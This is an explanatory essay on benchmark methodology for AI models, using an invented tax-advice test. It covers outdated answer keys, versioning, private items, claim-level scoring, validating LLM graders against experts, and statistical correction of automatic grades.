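Suppose four tested models all contradict the reference answer to the Brisbane item and output that the owner gets the full 50% discount. They cite the ATO's web page, which is easy to misread on this point. The reference answer stays at 20% despite the models' agreement, because Treasury's explanatory material supports that figure.

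The experts shouldn't know which model disputed an answer, or whether the answer was disputed at all. If they receive only disputed items, they will come to expect errors. The team can prevent this by mixing in undisputed items, which may also reveal mistakes that all the models share. If no source settles a question, the team should remove it and report how many questions were removed.

### Answers that go out of date

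Medical answers, like tax answers, go out of date. MedCalc-Bench includes questions on converting an opioid dose into the equivalent dose of morphine. Older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, while its current guidance uses 4.7. A patient taking 80 mg of methadone a day has an equivalent dose of 960 mg under the old rule and 376 mg under the new one. Ye and colleagues found that some US states still publish the old figures, so the jurisdiction matters as well as the date.

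Krohn-Grimberghe found other outdated rules in the benchmark's scripts, including an older version of MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease. A model that used the current version could lose the point.

A question with a fixed date, such as the full Brisbane item, mostly avoids this problem, unless the law changes retrospectively. The open version has no date, so its answer may change in July 2027. The team should keep some undated questions, because people ask them and they show whether a model's knowledge is current. But once an undated question reaches the date set for its next check, the team should stop using it until an expert has checked it.

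For tax thresholds and rates, the expiry date can be the end of the tax year, which is 30 June in Australia. For a rule that Parliament has already voted to change, it is the day before the change takes effect. Other rules might be checked once a year.

Some changes come without notice, so each item should also link to its source. Every row of CitizenQuery-UK includes the address of the gov.uk page it came from. Because that page can change, the invented team should also save a copy of the passage that supports each answer and have a program compare it with the live page every week. If the passage has changed, the program suspends the items that depend on it and sends them to an expert. Most changes will be harmless rewording, so the expert should first review items where a number or date has changed.

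This method misses a change in the law if the official page is updated late, so the team also needs expiry dates and should subscribe to the tax authority's announcements.

Majithia and colleagues expected CitizenQuery-UK to go out of date almost immediately after release, because gov.uk changes constantly. They described their human review as "a snapshot in time". In February 2026 they were developing software to publish periodic "diffs", lists of changes like those programmers use to track code. Regenerating the changed items would take little effort, but a language model would write the new answers and the original review would not cover them, so experts would need to check a random sample from each update.

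### Versions and old scores

Corrections make old scores hard to compare with new ones. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) scored GPT-4 on the original and corrected versions of a set of office tasks, and the score rose from 49% to 57%. The corrections changed the reference answer or wording of only 56 tasks (8%), but they also made the grading of some others fairer.

MedCalc-Bench shows what can go wrong when versions aren't clear. Its makers published version 1.0 with their 2024 paper and released versions 1.1 and 1.2 in November 2025. A month later they started a separate "Verified" edition. Ye and colleagues estimate that version 1.2 replaced about 70% of the original test items, which made it closer to a new test than a correction. In their brief release notes, the makers didn't explain how they had chosen or checked the new labels.

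Ye and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 62.6% on version 1.0 and 80.5% on version 1.2. Anthropic had published a score of 54.4% in January 2026 without naming the version. Ye and colleagues concluded that Anthropic had probably used version 1.0, because their own score on that version was closer to 54.4%. Anyone who compared Anthropic's figure with another model's score on version 1.2 could have picked the wrong model.

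The invented team can avoid this by numbering every release and never changing a published one. Version 1.1 might correct some answers in version 1.0, while version 2.0 might add or replace questions. The release notes should list the old answer, the new answer and the reason for each change. Anyone who publishes a score should state which version they used.

The team should also save the full text of every reply from a tested model. Xiao and Cai point out that a team can rescore old replies if only the answer key or the scoring was wrong, but has to collect new replies if the question changes.

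| Change | Example | Saved replies |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer was always wrong | The program omitted the zero rule | Rescore them |
| The criteria were too strict | They rejected 20.03% when the key had 20% | Rescore them |
| The question needs another fact | It omitted the purchase date | Ask the models again |
| The law has changed | An undated question after July 2027 | Keep the old scores and ask again for the new version |
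| No source settles the answer | Treasury has not decided | Remove the item and recalculate every model's score |

It would be unfair to rescore old replies after the law changes. A model that gave the right discount in 2026 was correct at the time, even if Parliament later replaced that discount.

The team should rescore every model it has tested, including those no longer in use. Otherwise only the newest models benefit from the corrections, and progress looks faster than it was. If neither a model nor its saved replies are available, the team should mark the old score as based on an earlier version of the reference answers.

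### Keeping some items private

Keeping part of a test private makes contamination easier to detect. CitizenQuery-UK has three public portions and one private portion. The invented team could hold back 500 of its 2,000 generated cases, chosen at random but with all versions of a question kept together, and compare each model's scores on the public and private cases. A model that does much better on the public cases was probably trained on them.

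The private items need the same expert checks as the public ones. After a few years they may even contain more errors, because outsiders normally can't find and report them. Krohn-Grimberghe, like Ye and colleagues, could find MedCalc-Bench's faults only because its questions, answers and scripts were public. The team could let a few outside experts inspect the private items under a confidentiality agreement, and publish some of them each year as it writes replacements. Outsiders could then check the published items, and if they found many errors, the remaining private answers would probably need work too.

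## Grading answers and reporting scores from the three portions

Even with a correct answer key, a test gives wrong scores if the grading is poor. Free-text advice is especially hard to grade because a good reply often includes points missing from the reference answer.

### Scoring a reply claim by claim

A common method is to split both texts into separate claims and compare those. Majithia and colleagues did this for 11 models on CitizenQuery-UK. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, split each reference answer into facts and each reply into claims. It then decided whether the reference facts supported each claim. The researchers calculated the score from those verdicts:

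precision = supported claims ÷ all claims in the reply

recall = supported claims ÷ facts in the reference answer, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

K is the number of facts in the reference answer. F1@K is high only when precision and recall are both high.

To see the effect on a longer answer, suppose the reference answer to the open version of the Brisbane question contains five facts. The first four are that the owner must have held the flat for at least a year, that capital losses come off the gain first, that the full discount is 50%, and that time as a foreign resident after 8 May 2012 reduces the discount. The fifth is the formula.

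| Invented reply | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Long and correct | 11 | 5 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Short, and promises the full 50% | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The long reply covers all five facts and adds six correct points, including that a visa doesn't settle tax residency. Yet it loses more than a third of the marks and scores lower than a reply that would lead the owner to claim too much.

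The grading criteria described earlier avoid this, because they don't penalise extra correct points. The invented team passes a reply if it meets every "must" and breaks no "must not", whatever its length.

F1@K can also reward a model for repeating a correct fact, which Majithia and colleagues meant it to prevent. Recall counts the supported claims in the reply, not the reference facts they cover. A reply that gave the one-year rule in five different wordings, and nothing else, would score 1.00 unless the splitting step merged the duplicates.

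### What CitizenQuery-UK's grader must have accepted

These are the results for six of the models when they saw no example answers:

| Model | Average F1@K | Median F1@K | Standard deviation | Claims beyond the number in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (also the grader) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 8.4 |
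| Qwen3 32B (the generator's family) | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 6.6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 5.7 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average score, 0.87, and also the longest replies, with an average of 16.6 more claims than the reference answer. Strict grading, in which each reference fact can support only one claim, could hardly have produced both figures. Under that rule, a reply with 16.6 extra claims would score at most K ÷ (K + 8.3), where K is the number of facts in the reference answer. A score of 0.87 would need about 57 facts, but the reference answers average only 499 characters, or roughly 80 words.

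Suppose instead that a typical reference answer has ten facts, so that a typical Claude reply makes about 27 claims. Even with perfect recall, a score of 0.87 requires a precision of 77%, so the grader must have counted about 21 claims as supported by ten facts. Majithia and colleagues don't report this count, which is an inference from their averages and a guess of ten facts. A few very long replies could distort the averages, but the 1,024-token cap on replies leaves little room for that.

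Another of their results suggests that extra claims don't usually lower a reply's score. When the researchers showed the models three example answers, six models wrote shorter replies, and five of those six scored lower.

There are two likely explanations. Several claims can follow from one fact, and the researchers noticed that very long replies, such as Claude's, repeated information. The grader may also have accepted claims that it judged true but that weren't in the reference answer. If so, it was relying partly on its own knowledge of British government, which a reference answer is supposed to make unnecessary. Comparing a few dozen accepted claims with the reference facts would show which explanation is right. The researchers compared a sample of 100 outputs with human judgements and describe the agreement as strong, but they give no agreement rate for this step.

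The ranking is also uncertain. The model used as the grader came third, ahead of ChatGPT 5.2, and Majithia and colleagues warn that its score may reflect self-preference. They tested the ChatGPT models on only 500 questions, so ChatGPT 5.2's average has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and its three-point gap to the grader is barely larger than chance could explain. ChatGPT 5.2 had a higher median than Claude, but its very low-scoring replies pulled its average down. People asking about benefits would probably do better with the model that gives fewer very bad answers, so evaluators should publish the share of low-scoring replies as well as the average.

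Before scoring, a small classifier removed refusals, including replies that only pointed out a mistaken assumption in the question. Removing such replies would be wrong for many of the cases in *MedRedFlag*, where clinicians corrected the patient's question instead of answering it. It made little difference here because the classifier removed less than 1.4% of any model's replies. The classifier also wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150, so only Kimi K2's refusal rate was clearly higher than such errors could explain.

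### Checking the grader against experts

The invented team can measure its own grader's errors. Experts mark model A's replies to the 200 randomly drawn threads without seeing the grader's verdicts:

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | 150 | 20 | 170 |
| Grader fails | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The grader's verdict matches the experts' on 174 replies, or 87%, but passing every reply would match it on 78%. The grader passes 96% of the good replies and fails only 55% of the bad ones. The team should report those two rates separately, because the people most at risk are those who get the 20 bad replies that the grader passed.

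High agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either, as *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows. In the worst case, a grader that agrees with the truth 87% of the time could make all its errors in one model's favour and all its errors against another. It would then score the first model 13 points too high and the second 13 points too low, so it could reverse the order of two models up to 26 points apart. In practice, the order of ten leading models changed a lot when Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, as the key.

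Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a way to decide whether a grader is good enough to replace a human one:

1. At least three people and the grader mark the same 50 to 100 replies.
2. The team sets one person aside. It counts the replies on which the grader matches the remaining people at least as well as that person does, and the replies on which the person matches them at least as well as the grader does.
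3. A statistical test checks whether the grader's count falls short of the person's by less than a fixed allowance. The allowance reflects the lower cost of automatic grading. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 percentage points when the people are experts and 10 when they are crowdworkers.
4. The team repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests. The grader passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

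Suppose the invented team compares its grader with one tax adviser on 100 replies. The two match the other advisers equally well on 75 replies, the adviser matches them better on 15, and the grader matches them better on 10. Ties count for both, so the adviser scores 90 and the grader scores 85. The five-point gap has a standard error of about five points, which puts it well inside the 20-point allowance. The grader therefore passes against this adviser despite doing slightly worse. Passing shows that the grader is good enough for its price, but not that it is as good as an expert.

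Calderon and colleagues tested six models from the time of GPT-4o on ten datasets, including three that experts had labelled. Without examples in the prompt, all six models failed on two of those three, and only GPT-4o and its smaller version passed on the third. With four marked examples in the prompt, three models passed on one of the two datasets where all had failed. A team should therefore give its grader some expert-marked replies as examples, but must test it on different replies.

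The alternative annotator test has two weaknesses that matter for tax advice. First, a grader can do well by giving the most common verdict. On one part of a test of summaries, the human annotators gave the top mark 89% of the time, and a small Mistral model passed because it gave high marks about as often. Second, the test treats the experts' collective view as the truth, so a grader that shares their mistakes also passes. The invented team can add replies with a known error as hidden checks, such as one that gives a former foreign resident the full discount, and count how many the grader catches.

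Agreement rates from other projects are a poor substitute for such checks. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known figures for expert fields. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better of two replies to each of 25 questions in their field, and GPT-4 did the same. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, while the dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field, which is only one question out of 25. GPT-4 often treated more detailed replies as clearer, and it overlooked harmful advice that the experts caught.

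GPT-4 is long out of date, so those figures are mainly of historical interest. The more recent models in *Agreement Is Not Validity* matched human answers about as closely as the invented grader does (kappa 0.57). But those models were diagnosing pupils' difficulties in mathematics, and a newer grader given the text of the law might do much better on tax advice.

### Correcting automatic grades with a few expert ones

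The 3,000 threads without expert answers are still useful, because the team can grade the replies automatically and then correct for the grader's average error. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference:

corrected score = automatic pass rate on the large set + (expert pass rate − automatic pass rate) on the small set

The grader passes 86% of model A's replies to the 3,000 threads. On the 200 threads that experts also graded, the grader passes 85% and the experts pass 78%. The corrected score is 86% + (78% − 85%) = 79%.

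The standard error depends on how much the automatic grades vary in the large set and how much the two kinds of grade differ in the small one:

√[0.86 × 0.14 / 3,000 + (0.13 − 0.07²) / 200] ≈ 0.026

Here 0.13 is the share of the 200 replies on which the grader and the experts disagree, and 0.07 is the difference between their pass rates. The standard error is 2.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 84%. The 200 expert grades alone would give 78% with a standard error of 2.9 points. Grading 3,000 more replies automatically therefore reduces the standard error about as much as having experts grade another 58.

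That is a small gain, but the team needs the correction to use the automatic grades. Without the correction, the team would report 86% with a standard error of 0.6 points and be very confident in a score about seven points too high.

Dorner and colleagues describe taking a weighted average of the corrected score and the experts' own pass rate. The corrected score gets less weight when the automatic grades follow the expert ones less closely. Here it gets about two-thirds. The estimate stays just under 79%, and its standard error falls to 2.4 points, the precision that nearly 300 expert grades would give on their own, instead of 200. With the ideal weight, the result is never less precise than the expert grades alone.

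### When the correction is valid

The small set and the large set must come from the same population. The invented team meets this condition because it drew the 200 threads at random from all 3,200 usable uncertified threads.

Certified threads may not work as the small set, because moderators didn't choose them at random. Suppose experts graded replies to 200 certified threads, where the questions are easier to judge. If the grader passed 180 and the experts passed 176, the correction would be only two points. Applying that correction to the 3,000 uncertified threads would give a score of 84% instead of 79%.

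Generated cases don't meet the condition at all. If the grader passed 92% of model A's replies to the 2,000 generated cases, subtracting the seven points measured on real threads would give 85%, which wouldn't be a sound score for either the generated cases or the public's questions. The team could instead have experts grade a random sample of replies to the generated cases. This would give a sound score for the generated set, but still wouldn't show how well the model answers real people.

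The grader also has to work the same way on both sets. The 3,000 threads have no reference answers, so the team mustn't give the grader the experts' answers to the 200 threads when it grades those threads for this purpose. With those answers, the grader would make fewer mistakes on the 200, and the team would underestimate the grader's error on the 3,000. The team can still give the grader the relevant law or official guidance, as long as it does so for every thread.

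Finally, experts need to grade replies from each tested model, because the automatic grader may be more lenient with one model than with another. Suppose the grader passes 84% of model B's replies to the 3,000 threads. On the 200 expert-graded threads, the grader passes 166 replies and the experts pass 160, a difference of three percentage points, so B's corrected score is 81%. Model A led by two points on the automatic grades but trails by two after correction, and either gap could be due to chance.

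This adds to the cost each time a new model comes out. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of how well models handle executives' decisions, notes that a different panel of human graders would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the organisers lose access to the original experts. The invented team should ask its experts whether they will be available next year.

### How much automatic grading can save

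Grading more replies automatically soon stops helping. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail grades, no unbiased correction of this general kind can multiply the value of the expert grades by more than

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the expert and automatic grades. In the invented example ρ² is about 0.35, so the limit is 1.5. Even with a million automatically graded threads, the 200 expert grades would be worth only about 306.

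Their main result concerns new models that may be better than the grader. If the grader is right no more often than the model it grades, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so automatic grading can at best halve the number of expert grades a team needs. Suppose a model gives 950 good replies and 50 bad ones, and the grader makes 50 mistakes. At best, the grader fails all 50 bad replies but also fails 50 good ones, so half the replies it fails are good.

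This limit doesn't apply to the invented grader, because its 87% agreement is higher than model A's 78% pass rate. The general version of the theorem covers better graders, and its limit here would be a factor of about 3.4. The actual factor is only 1.5 because the grader misses so many bad replies.

Experiments by Dorner and colleagues support the theory. On a general knowledge test, gains above a factor of two were possible only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of a simple pass or fail helped somewhat, but the gain stayed below a factor of two when the tested model was stronger than the grader. Earlier projects that used this kind of correction rarely gained more than 50%.

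The factor-of-two limit applies to tasks where grading is about as hard as answering. A reference answer can make grading much easier, since checking that a reply gives a discount of 20% takes less knowledge than working out the discount. The certified and expert sets may therefore benefit more from automatic grading than the 3,000 threads without answers.

Later work tries to get more out of what a team knows about its grader. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds two rates into the estimate, the share of good replies that the grader passes and the share of bad ones. The basic idea takes one line of algebra. If b is the true share of good replies, the automatic pass rate should be

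0.86 = 0.96b + 0.45(1 − b)

which gives b ≈ 80%, close to the 79% from the other method. The paper also has a version for graders that are more accurate on some kinds of reply than on others. That would suit the invented team if its grader handles work deductions well but often misses errors about residency. However, the team would need enough expert grades of each kind to measure the rates, and 200 threads don't go far once it divides them by subject.

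### What to publish

The team should publish a separate score for each portion of the test. The table combines the results for real threads with the scores for models A and B from the earlier example of a false gap. Those scores are from before the team corrected the generated answers. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

| | Model A (the generator) | Model B | Questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
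| Certified set, 400 items | 83% (79% to 87%) | 83% (79% to 87%) | Those that moderators chose to certify |
| Uncertified real threads, corrected with 200 expert-graded ones | 79% (74% to 84%) | 81% (76% to 86%) | The other usable threads on the forum |
| Generated set, 2,000 items | 87% (86% to 88%) | 81% (79% to 83%) | Those that model A wrote |

A single score would hide this. If the team averaged the 2,600 items with reference answers, model A would get about 86% and model B about 81%, because most of those items are generated cases. Readers would conclude that model A gives better tax advice, although it does no better than model B on the real questions.

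The generated set has the narrowest intervals but the least reliable scores. The intervals account only for chance in which questions the test includes, not for errors in the reference answers. They are also calculated as if rewordings of one question were separate questions. The team should print the estimated error rate of the reference answers next to the score.

Readers should also be able to see whether the models rank in the same order on each portion. Here, A is clearly ahead on the generated set but not on the real threads. Rankings can also differ between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on the benchmark index of the research group Epoch AI. On software engineering alone, Claude led by 167 to 164.

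Whether models are tested on benchmark questions or real work can matter more. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the benchmark index, but Astra scored 17 points lower than Fable when people graded the work by hand. The size of that gap is uncertain because Epoch uses few tasks. The previous round, a month earlier, had 11, and the leading Claude and GPT models of the time both scored 65%. Even so, a team choosing between the two models on the index alone would have missed a difference that might matter a great deal in its own work.

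Those percentages are shares of grading criteria met, and they can make the work sound better than it was. Describing the earlier round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% is still a failed task, because an employer would reject the work or send it back. Tax advice that meets four of five criteria may be useless if the one it misses is the residency rule. The invented team should therefore publish the share of replies that pass outright, and can add the average share of criteria met.

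Each set of results should also come with:

- the exact names and versions of the generator and the grader, and any known connection between them and the tested models
- the share of good replies and the share of bad replies that the grader passes, for each tested model
- the number of expert-graded replies, how the team chose them, and whether the experts could see the automatic grades
- the version of the test set and the grader's full instructions

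Many published tests leave out too much for outsiders to judge them. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* summarised Epoch AI's latest reviews of eight benchmarks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The reviewers verified one, found three flawed, and didn't have enough information to reach a verdict on the other four.
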